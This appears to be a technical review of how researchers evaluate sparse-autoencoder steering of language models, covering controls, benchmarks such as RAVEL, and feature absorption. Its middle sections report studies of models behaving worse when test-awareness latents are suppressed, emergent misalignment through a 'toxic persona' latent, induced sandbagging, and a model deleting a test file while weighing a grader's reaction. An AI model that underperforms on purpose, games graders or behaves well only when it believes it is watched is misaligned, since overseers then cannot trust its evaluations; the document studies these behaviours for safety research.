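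The text degraded less in Gemma-2-2B, where a similar latent had a label about AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans. At a coefficient of −200, the share of answers written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, while disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Lexical diversity was 0.98 of normal, and 88.9% of answers were intact. The new voice and the disclaimer must have appeared together in 22 of the 36 answers, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer. The new voice appeared when they suppressed the latent, so it doesn't contradict the label as directly as the Qwen result does.

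The Qwen label may have been too narrow from the start. When Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the latent from the unsteered answers where it was most active, both runs described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. That description fits the contemplative voice fairly well. Two runs on answers steered at +500 both gave "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The last part of that label probably reflects the choice of prompts, because the steered answers included recipes and the unsteered ones were all introspective. A sweep of strengths can therefore reveal a bad label as well as one that fits only part of the range.

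A sweep can also mislead if nobody reads the text. Another Qwen latent, labelled "metaphysical questions", seemed to reverse its effect at high strength. Philosophical vocabulary appeared in 51.4% of answers at +500 but only 1.4% at +1,000. The share fell because the model's output broke down, with 88.9% of answers at +1,000 degenerate. A third latent, about humans creating art, behaved as its label would suggest, raising the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 50.0% to 98.6% at +500 with no sign of looping.

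To see how common such changes of voice are, the researchers swept their 50 top-ranked Qwen latents, generating 12,000 answers. Their pre-registered rule flagged one latent, whose steered output was strings of comma-separated words. The rule would also have missed the disclaimer latent, because it required a drop in the latent's usual vocabulary, which rose at +500. They therefore give no estimate of how often labels fail in this way.

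### Suppressing three latents together

The joint test in Qwen used latents for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at −500 didn't impair performance on the practical tasks, but suppressing all three at that strength often produced answers with an outline but no content. One recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

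Three edits at −500 also make a larger push than one. The three decoder directions have cosine similarities of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of their sum is

$$\lVert \hat d_1 + \hat d_2 + \hat d_3 \rVert = \sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

The joint push therefore has a length of about 955, so the fair comparison is with a single edit at about −1,000. The researchers made that comparison and also tested 50 random directions and five other sets of three latents. The latents in these sets were active on practical prompts but not specific to introspective ones, and each set matched the original in the length of its summed directions.

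| Edit in Qwen | Size of push | Answers with placeholder text | Flagged by repetition rules | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three latents together | 955 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy latent alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three | About 950 | 0 of 360 | 8.3 to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

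The 95% interval for the rate of flagged answers is 4.8 to 18.7% for the three latents, compared with 0.1 to 0.5% for random directions and 0 to 1.1% for the other sets. On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 for the three latents, 2 of 400 for random directions and 0 of 60 for the other sets. The gap was wider after reading the flagged answers, because all seven from the joint edit contained invented names or codes, while three of the six from random directions contained ordinary abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)".

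The joint edit failed in a distinctive way, but it was not unusually destructive overall. Editing the other sets of latents triggered the repetition rules more often, in one case on more than half the answers. The placeholder detector looks for capital-letter codes in brackets and strings like "Vc. 100+", which closely match what the joint edit produced, so it would miss other kinds of empty text.

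Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three latents can stand in for one another and that the model needs at least some of them to fill sentences with meaningful content. Their data fit this account but don't rule out a simpler one. Adding three directions with the same coefficient is mathematically a single push along their sum, and this combined direction may simply have an odd effect in Qwen. Suppressing the latents in pairs doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because most recipes and tyre instructions stayed readable but the pushes were also smaller, at about 700 to 790. The explanation of a car engine broke down under every pair, and also under each latent alone at −1,000.

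Much of the difference between joint and single edits elsewhere in the study comes from the size of the edit. When the researchers turned the three Qwen latents up to +500, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 32 of 36 practical answers, compared with 0 of 45 when they turned up only the philosophy latent to +500. When they turned that single latent up to +1,000, which matches the joint edit in size, the vocabulary appeared in 25 of 45 answers.

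In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three latents at −10 triggered the repetition rules on 20.8% of practical answers, while suppressing only one at −10 triggered them on none. Raising the single edit to 17.9, the size of the joint edit, increased its rate to 12.5% and reduced diversity by about as much as the joint edit did. In Gemma, the rate was 58.3% with three latents at +200 and 0% with one. The paper has no single-latent result at 345, the size of that joint edit, but the rate at +400 was 38.9%.

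### Random directions are an easy control to beat

Editing latents had a larger effect than random directions in the Gemma and Llama comparisons, but not in the Qwen comparison. In Gemma, random directions of matched size triggered the repetition rules on 1.7% of practical answers, compared with 58.3% for the joint edit. In Llama, random directions left lexical diversity at 0.90 of normal, while suppressing one latent at the same size cut it to 0.27. In Qwen, random directions and the single philosophy latent both cut diversity to 0.65.

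The Llama result came from practical prompts, on topics such as soup and tyres, and a latent labelled as encyclopedic text about AI capabilities, which has no obvious connection with them. A latent can therefore do much more damage than a random direction even when its label is irrelevant to the prompt. This is plausibly because an SAE learns directions along which hidden states vary, so later layers are more likely to respond to them. If so, a larger effect than random directions produce shows only that the model is sensitive to the chosen direction. Unrelated latents of matched size are a stricter control, especially if they are active on similar text.

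Random directions are useful controls because they show how much damage comes from the size of the edit alone. They should be tested the same way as the chosen latent. For example, if a researcher searches for the strength at which the latent has its largest effect, they should run the same search for each control direction.

### What the repetition rules missed

The repetition rules in this study flag an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked them against lexical diversity for every setting from which they drew a conclusion. A few of the settings show how far the two measures can diverge:

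| Model and edit | Coefficient | Flagged by repetition rules | Lexical diversity | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, three latents, practical prompts | +500 | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |
| Qwen, philosophy latent, practical prompts | +1,000 | 2.2% | 0.39 | 4.4% |
| Gemma, three latents, practical prompts | −200 | 2.8% | 0.76 | 11.1% |
| Gemma, disclaimer latent, introspective prompts | +200 | 0% | 0.89 | 44.4% |
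| Llama, AI-capabilities latent, practical prompts | +10 | 0% | 1.09 | 83.3% |

In the first row, the rules found no failures, even though diversity had fallen to about a third of normal and no answer was intact. Philosophical vocabulary did enter Qwen's recipes, but the text was so badly damaged that this doesn't show the model can write a coherent philosophical recipe. The Llama row is better evidence because the latent's vocabulary entered 50 to 80% of practical answers while diversity stayed normal.

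Diversity scores also miss failures. Suppressing the three Qwen latents at −1,000 left the diversity score at 0.95, but the repetition rules flagged 30.6% of answers. Perplexity would have been misleading here, because under the unsteered model the comma-separated strings had only 1.3 times the perplexity of normal text, while the contemplative voice had 6.8 times.

The researchers chose the thresholds for counting an answer as intact by inspection and did not have people rate the text. Their samples are small and come from few prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Accounting for this similarity widened the interval around the 87.5% disclaimer rate from 79–93% to 77–97%. The SAEs for Qwen and Gemma were trained on the base versions of those models, so only the Llama results avoid a mismatch between SAE and model.

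### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Model developers use latent steering to investigate why a model behaves as it does, which makes controls more important. For example, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They searched for the latents behind this change in GPT-4o.

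They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer. They then compared latent activity before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions and selected the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most. They added each latent's decoder direction at every token, first at one fixed strength. For the most promising latents, they tuned the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

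The strongest latent was called "toxic persona" because it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character, and turning it down in the misaligned versions made malicious answers less common.

The main text reports no comparison with random directions of matched size, but two other comparisons partly make up for this. One is the test in both directions. A large disturbance might easily make a good model misbehave, but it is less likely to make a misbehaving model behave well while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent. This argument is weakened by the fragility of the misalignment. Brief fine-tuning on correct health advice nearly removed it, so random pushes might have weakened it too.

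The other comparison is between latents. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Generic damage to the model would not easily explain this difference.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI selected the latents using the same 44 questions on which they reported the main misalignment scores, so the effects are probably somewhat overstated. The results are still good evidence that these directions can cause and suppress misaligned behaviour. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through any one of them, since no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of a single latent. The researchers also point out that this was an easy case because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short.

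*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same test in both directions to open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It uses the steering strength that gives the highest misalignment rate while keeping incoherence at or below 10%. Control directions tested at only one strength would be at a disadvantage compared with a latent whose strength was chosen this way.

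### Awareness of being tested in Claude

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic has tried to measure this effect by suppressing directions linked to that recognition and checking whether behaviour gets worse. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes 100 scenarios that gave the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting incriminating files. Without steering, the model never took a misaligned action, and in more than 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it was being tested. Researchers then suppressed 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were decoder directions of SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts.

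Suppressing any of the 14 chosen latents made the model mention testing significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1 to 5% of scenarios and in 8 to 9% at most. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE latents with pushes of the same length. This reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions.

This control is stricter than random directions and makes general damage a less likely explanation. By the formula above, one vector would beat all ten controls by luck 9% of the time, but luck is a weaker explanation for several vectors doing so. The researchers tuned the strength by hand to get large visible effects, and they left garbled transcripts out of the analysis.

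The control can't show that the vectors represent only awareness of testing, because vectors that also carried some ethical content would give the same result. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considers it less likely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the text that activates the latents refers to good or bad behaviour. In one example, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about the deletion. The researchers suggest that the model may have stopped considering ethics, or that the edit may have impaired its reasoning.

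The effect also depended on the scenario. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 tests of research sabotage, but stayed at zero in tests involving financial crimes. The latents' activity without steering gave weaker evidence than steering did. In an earlier version of the model, the activity of four of the latents predicted misaligned answers only slightly better than chance. A latent that has a large effect when steering changes it a great deal may explain little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on awareness of testing, and noted that even the steered model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

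The same control led to a weaker conclusion for Claude Opus 4.5 later that year. Anthropic suppressed SAE latents and contrast vectors at 0.25 times the average norm of the hidden state, roughly the highest strength at which strange outputs stayed negligible. In automated audits, where another model probes for bad behaviour, this modestly increased misaligned behaviour. But random latents had similar but weaker effects, so Anthropic attributed part of the change to the disturbance itself. On tests of sycophancy and cooperation in deceiving users, random latents sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen vectors. The chosen and random vectors differed most clearly in a blackmail test, where some of the chosen vectors slightly increased misconduct and the random ones did not.

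Tim Hua, whose contrasting prompts Anthropic had used for Opus 4.5, argued in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the suppression should have gone further, with steering at several layers until the model no longer mentioned testing at all. A commenter replied that this might mainly stop the model from talking about tests without making it less aware of them. The objection matters because researchers usually check whether suppression has worked by looking for mentions of testing. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model has significant awareness of testing and doesn't always express it.

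By April 2026, Anthropic had steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing three contrast vectors, rather than SAE latents, across all layers. The control vectors came from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Suppressing the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users' attempts at misuse, while the controls had smaller or nonsignificant effects.

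Latent steering can only test concepts that the SAE has learned. In one transcript from the same card, where the model deleted a test file, another interpretability tool indicated that the model was considering how a grader would react. The researchers found no SAE latent for awareness of graders and suspected that their SAE was too small to have learned one. A list of latents that had no effect therefore doesn't rule out that a concept missing from the SAE influenced the behaviour. The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the behavioural effects of test awareness as modest so far, though Anthropic still considers the trend worth watching.

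### Unrelated latents in a sandbagging test

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic looked for it in Opus 4.5 by suppressing vectors for test awareness and refusal while the model answered biology questions. Scores did not change significantly, as expected if the model was already doing its best. But scores would also have stayed about the same if suppressing those vectors couldn't undo sandbagging, so the method first needs to be tested on a model known to sandbag.

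*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes a small test of this kind. The researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B to answer as many questions as possible incorrectly, on the pretext that it would otherwise be judged dangerous and shut down. Accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered with 15 latents, one at a time and at four strengths. Five concerned deception or testing, five concerned expertise or accuracy, and five were meant to be unrelated. They measured success as the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

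$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{steered}} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

The last column below converts their recovery rates back into accuracy.

| Edit | Group | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Random selection probability word problems", −1.0 | Unrelated | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability", −1.0 | Deception or testing | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| "Japanese emoticons", +0.5 | Unrelated | About 21.8% | 25.0% |
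| Telling the model that this was not a test | No steering | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The latent whose label almost describes sandbagging did well, but an unrelated latent did slightly better and the emoticon latent was close behind. Without the unrelated group for comparison, the second row could easily have been mistaken for evidence that suppressing a deception latent restores hidden abilities. The researchers call their results ambiguous and suggest that the edits may have acted partly as noise.

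The accuracies support that suggestion. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The sandbagging model scored below that because it was avoiding correct answers. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, so none of the three latent edits raised accuracy measurably above guessing. An edit that only scrambled the model's choice of letter would produce a recovery of about 22%.

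## Effects on related concepts

Editing a latent can produce the intended change but also alter how the model handles related concepts. For example, turning up a latent for gender bias may change how a model answers questions about old people as well as women. Related concepts are especially likely to be affected because a model learns them from the same texts and may store them in overlapping directions. Measuring this takes two scores, one for whether the target concept changed and one for whether related concepts stayed the same.

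### Scoring the target and its neighbours

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a data set for this purpose. It covers five kinds of entity with several attributes each, including 3,552 cities labelled with their country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test whether some latents control which country the model places a city in, researchers run the model on a sentence about Paris and another about Tokyo, then copy the values of those latents from the Tokyo run into the Paris run. The model should then complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

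Let $E$ be the original city, $E'$ the city that supplies the values, $A$ the target attribute and $\hat y_A$ the model's answer about it. The scores are

$$\text{cause} = P(\hat y_A = A_{E'}), \qquad \text{isolation} = \operatorname*{mean}_{B \neq A} P(\hat y_B = B_E)$$

and the overall score is their average. An overall score of 0.5 is worth nothing if the two cities share no attributes. Copying no latents gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, while copying the entire hidden state gives the reverse. If many pairs of cities share a continent, these trivial edits score even higher.

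The test is strict in counting a change of continent as a failure. A country determines its continent, so a model that moved Paris to Japan would be consistent in also moving it to Asia. Language is a fairer attribute to test, since people in a Japanese Paris could still speak French. The test is also lenient, because the values it copies all come from real text, while steering often pushes a latent far beyond its natural range. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that steering at those strengths leaves related attributes unchanged.

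### Social biases that move together

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) is an early study of steering in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has long since replaced. It steered with each of 29 latents related to social bias and politics, chosen from the SAE behind the Golden Gate demonstration, at strengths from −20 to 20. For the details of the edit, it refers to the earlier paper on that SAE, in which strength was a multiple of the latent's highest value.

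The researchers measured general ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. For all 29 latents, MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, so they looked for changes in bias only within it. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of reliance on stereotypes, gave separate scores for nine kinds of bias, such as age, religion and disability. Other multiple-choice questions covered views on abortion and immigration.

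The table shows how much some of these scores changed as the strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Latent | Target | Change | Neighbour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% | Age bias | +13% |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50% | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% | | |

The gender latent affected age bias more than gender bias, although it doesn't necessarily become active in passages about age. The anti-abortion latent affected answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration latent did. Someone who chose latents by label and checked only the intended score would have missed both effects.

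*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows a similar drift in generated text. At a strength of 12, the gender latent made the model respond to a prompt about a nurse by remarking on the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

Some of this spillover may come from the model's own associations rather than the SAE. Durmus and colleagues also tried five prompts that gave the model views on abortion, from strongly in favour of abortion rights to strongly against. Across these prompts, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8% to 83.0%, and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.45%. The effect on immigration answers was about half as large as the effect on abortion answers, compared with 43% as large when steering with the anti-abortion latent. People who hold one of these views often hold the other, so a model trained on their writing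 could link the two whether it is prompted or steered.

Broad effects can also be useful. Turning up a latent for neutrality and impartiality lowered bias on all nine BBQ dimensions but slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ. Turning up a latent for multiple perspectives had a similar effect on bias without reducing accuracy. At a strength of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. BBQ lets a model answer that a question can't be settled, so a latent that makes this answer more likely could lower every bias score at once. That would be useful in an assistant, but it differs from removing nine stereotypes.

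Steering with a latent for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic took this as a sign of neutrality, but a model that had started to choose at random between two options would also score 50%.

The researchers also estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, and they applied the edits to the question as well as the answer, which may have changed how the model understood the question. Their 29 latents included one for Asian food, but they didn't use it or random directions as a control. The figures therefore show that side effects on neighbouring biases occur, but not how much larger they are than those of an arbitrary edit.

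### Country against continent in GPT-2 and Gemma

Factual attributes allow a cleaner test because each question has a known answer. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used the RAVEL benchmark to test four public SAEs for this small 2019 model. They kept the 40 cities with one-token names whose country and continent the model identified correctly. For each SAE, they trained a mask that selects which latents to copy from one city to another.

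The SAEs were compared with two other ways of dividing up the hidden state. The first copies its individual coordinates, called neurons in the paper. The second, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses labelled examples to learn directions that separate the two attributes. The table gives accuracy in percent after the model's first layer. The first two columns of figures are for edits to the country, and the last two are for edits to the continent.

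| What the mask copied | Country changed | Continent kept | Continent changed | Country kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| Bloom SAE (ReLU) | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 24 | 81 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end plus later layers | 86 | 33 | 32 | 82 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |

The best SAE scored 73 overall for both edits, about the same as the neurons, which scored 71 and 72. At layer 5 it scored 70, slightly below the neurons, and the other SAEs scored between 39 and 64.

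Even these modest scores may overstate how well the neurons and the best SAE performed. The mask copied 89% of the neurons to change the country and 12% to change the continent, which is close to copying all of them for country and none for continent. If about half of the city pairs shared a continent, those all-or-nothing edits would produce nearly the same scores. The OpenAI SAE's mask was less extreme, copying about 70% of the active latents for country and 30% for continent, but the results were hardly different.

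The DAS result shows that GPT-2 stores the two attributes in directions that an edit can separate, so the model's associations can't explain the SAEs' failure. DAS's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities and DAS has many more adjustable parameters than a mask.

Poor reconstruction explains part of the failure. Even without an edit, GPT-2 kept only about half of its knowledge of these cities when run on the Bloom SAE's reconstruction. For one Apollo SAE the reported figure was 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the table's 86% success rate for changing the country.

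Newer SAEs on a larger model do better but still score well below supervised directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included RAVEL among eight tests for comparing SAEs. They used Gemma-2 2B and tested cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They trained each mask to meet both goals at once, using 7,000 examples, and tested it on another 3,000. Their supervised upper bound, a version of DAS, scored 0.87.

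*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives exact scores for two SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives a later result for a third SAE, trained on hidden states rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. All three SAEs take their input from the same layer.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Overall |
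|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 0.655 | 0.736 | 0.696 |
| Gemma Scope, 65,000 latents | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.706 |
| SAE on rescaled hidden states | 0.698 | 0.736 | 0.717 |
| Supervised directions | – | – | 0.87 |

The edit failed to change the target in about a third of cases and changed something else in about a quarter. Chanin repeated the test with different random seeds and found that two overall scores must differ by about 0.004 to be distinguishable. The gain from increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to 65,000 exceeds that threshold but is tiny compared with the remaining gap.

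An SAE's design and training also affect its RAVEL score. Of the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained, Matryoshka SAEs generally scored best at ordinary levels of sparsity. A Matryoshka SAE learns nested sets of latents, so that a small set has to capture broad concepts before larger sets add detail. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports lower RAVEL scores for SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions, which fits the weak Apollo scores on GPT-2. In the same study, a short fine-tune on 15 million tokens raised the scores of ReLU SAEs.

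Restoring the reconstruction error lowered the overall RAVEL score by about 0.02 in many of the SAEBench tests, probably because the error for Paris still contains some information about France. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the error out.

SAEs with nearly random directions do well on RAVEL, as they do on other standard evaluations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. With fixed random directions, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

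However, a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any unit direction perpendicular to it, the rule allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

A latent can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept, compared with typically about 0.02 between two random directions in this model. The drop with fully fixed directions suggests that the learned part accounts for much of the result. The result is still a reason for caution about editing one latent at a time, because the mask can combine any number of latents. A set of imprecise latents may separate two attributes that none of them separates alone.

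Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent was paired with the wrong vector. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. This is lower than a trivial edit should score, so the shuffled decoder must have damaged the hidden state as a whole. The control shows that RAVEL can detect a broken decoder, which is much easier than detecting an imprecise one.

### Changing one name in a sentence

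*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested whether SAEs can separate facts that a model tracks within a sentence. The test sentences followed the pattern "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". To complete the pattern, GPT-2 small has to track which name occurs once, which occurs twice, and which came first.

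The team worked on the activations of the attention heads known to handle this task, not on the residual stream. They first built a supervised dictionary by averaging. The vector for a once-mentioned "Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that property, minus the average over all sentences. Changing one attribute from $v$ to $v'$ then takes one subtraction and one addition:

$$a' = a - u_v + u_{v'}$$

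For comparison, the activation was replaced with the one from a sentence that differed only in that attribute. Checking whether an edit gives the same prediction as this replacement tests both whether it has the intended effect and whether it leaves other attributes alone, because an edit that disturbed the other name or the order would tend to give a different prediction. The supervised edits gave the same prediction as the replacement in more than 80% of cases.

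A search procedure chose which SAE latents to remove and add for each sentence, without using labels. In SAEs trained on sentences of this type, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the once-mentioned name. In SAEs trained on ordinary web text, any clear effect often required editing 32 or more latents.

An edit of that size may amount to replacing everything, so the team also measured how much of the reconstruction it removed. If $b$ is the decoder's constant, latent $i$ has the weight

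$$w_i = \frac{z_i\, d_i \cdot (\hat a - b)}{\lVert \hat a - b \rVert^2}$$

and the weights of all latents add up to 1. In the web-text SAEs, the removed weight often approached 1. These SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs with random, fixed decoder directions.

Makelov and colleagues tested one task on one small model and did not tune their SAEs thoroughly, so their result is weak evidence of how well a modern SAE would do on this task. But it shows why researchers who report that an edit had its intended effect should also report how many latents it changed and how much of the activation it replaced.

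### Removing one concept from a classifier

SAEBench has two other tests of separation, which use classifiers on the hidden state instead of the model's answers. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. For instance, if all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, it may use gender to predict profession. The test sets to zero the latents most strongly linked to gender, then measures accuracy on balanced data:

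$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 1 means that removing the latents raised accuracy to $A_{\text{ideal}}$.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. It zeroes the latents most relevant to class $i$ and records the drop in accuracy $\Delta_{ij}$ for the classifier of class $j$:

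$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, \Delta_{ii} - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, \Delta_{ij}$$

For the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin reports an SCR score of 0.287 with ten latents removed, which means the edit closed about 29% of the gap. The TPP score was 0.037, which means the edit lowered the accuracy of the intended classifier by only about four percentage points more than that of the others. Removing 500 latents raised TPP to 0.400, but an edit that large is not very precise.

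An SAE can do well on the gender test without having a latent for the concept of gender. The test uses *Bias in Bios*, a set of biographies full of words such as "she" and "his", and latents for those single words may be enough. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* demonstrates this for SHIFT, the method that SCR automates. In the original SHIFT experiment, on a very small Pythia model, the biased classifier scored 63% on balanced data, compared with 93% for one trained without the bias.

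| Change | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 selected latents | 88.5% | 76% |
| Remove only the 10 latents at the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Remove only the other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, then train at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Latents at the embedding can represent only the word itself, because no layer has yet combined information from different words. Those ten latents alone would score about 0.75 by the SCR formula. Deleting pronouns and titles worked even better at layer 1, but it reached only 86.5% at layer 4, where the original experiment trained its classifier.

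A commenter accepted that SHIFT had shown no advantage over deleting words, but pointed out that latents can expose a misleading pattern nobody had noticed. Word deletion works only for someone who already knows which words to delete. The post also criticizes researchers for mostly trying to separate easy pairs, such as gender and profession, and recommends pairs that matter for safety, such as doing what a person wants and doing what merely looks good to them.

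Chanin found further problems with both tests and advises against using either. On artificial data with known concepts, a perfect set of latents scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Better SAEs tended to score worse with 500 latents removed (a rank correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was positive, at 0.65, with ten removed. TPP scores had almost no correlation with SAE quality at that setting. On Gemma-2 2B, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer when the tests removed 500 latents. RAVEL did not show these failures, but partly because nobody could run it on artificial data, which contains no cities or languages.

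### Edits that are too narrow or too broad

SAE training favors representing each input with few active latents, which can divide concepts so that an edit misses part of its target. One way this happens is splitting, where several narrow latents share a broad concept. In the name-tracking task, the two names can appear in only two orders, but Makelov and colleagues found that their SAEs often used ten or more latents to represent the order. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences with no clear shared meaning, and the groups hardly overlapped. Setting one of these latents to zero changes only its own group. Increasing it on other sentences adds the concept along with whatever distinguishes that group.

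More training data would not necessarily prevent splitting. The team built a toy example with two clusters of data, where an SAE with many suitably placed random latents had a lower training loss than one with a single latent for each cluster. Splitting can therefore reduce the training loss even when it makes the latents worse for steering.

The other way is absorption, which happens when one concept implies another, as being an Indian city implies being an Asian city. Suppose the hidden state for Delhi is $a + i$ and the hidden state for Tokyo is $a + j$, where $a$, $i$ and $j$ are perpendicular unit directions for Asia, India and Japan. With a separate latent for each direction, representing Delhi takes two active latents. If the SAE's India latent has the direction $a + i$ instead, it takes only one, and the Asia latent can stay inactive. This lowers both common sparsity penalties, since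 the number of active latents falls from 2 to 1 and the sum of their values falls from 2 to about 1.41 if decoder directions have length 1.

The Asia latent now means "Asia except India", though its label may still be "Asia". This affects edits as follows:

| Edit | Intended result | Result after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Set "Asia" to zero | Asian cities lose Asia | Tokyo loses Asia, but Delhi keeps it |
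| Set "India" to zero | Delhi loses India only | Delhi loses India and Asia |
| Turn up "India" in text about Paris | Adds India | Adds India and Asia equally |

The first edit is too narrow and the other two are too broad. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the Asia direction would affect Delhi too, but it would also change text unrelated to Asia.

Absorption is rarely this tidy in practice. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might respond to 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. The main latent often stays weakly active, and several others make up the difference. To measure this, they train a classifier with direction $p$ for the concept and calculate how much of the concept comes from the absorbing latents:

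$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

In 2024, Anthropic suggested that a larger SAE might give stronger effects on the target concept and fewer on related ones. The SAEBench results mostly suggest the opposite. As SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs.

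Splitting may explain part of the fall in SCR. These are the scores that Chanin reports for two sizes of Gemma Scope SAE:

| Latents removed | 16,000-latent SAE | 65,000-latent SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |

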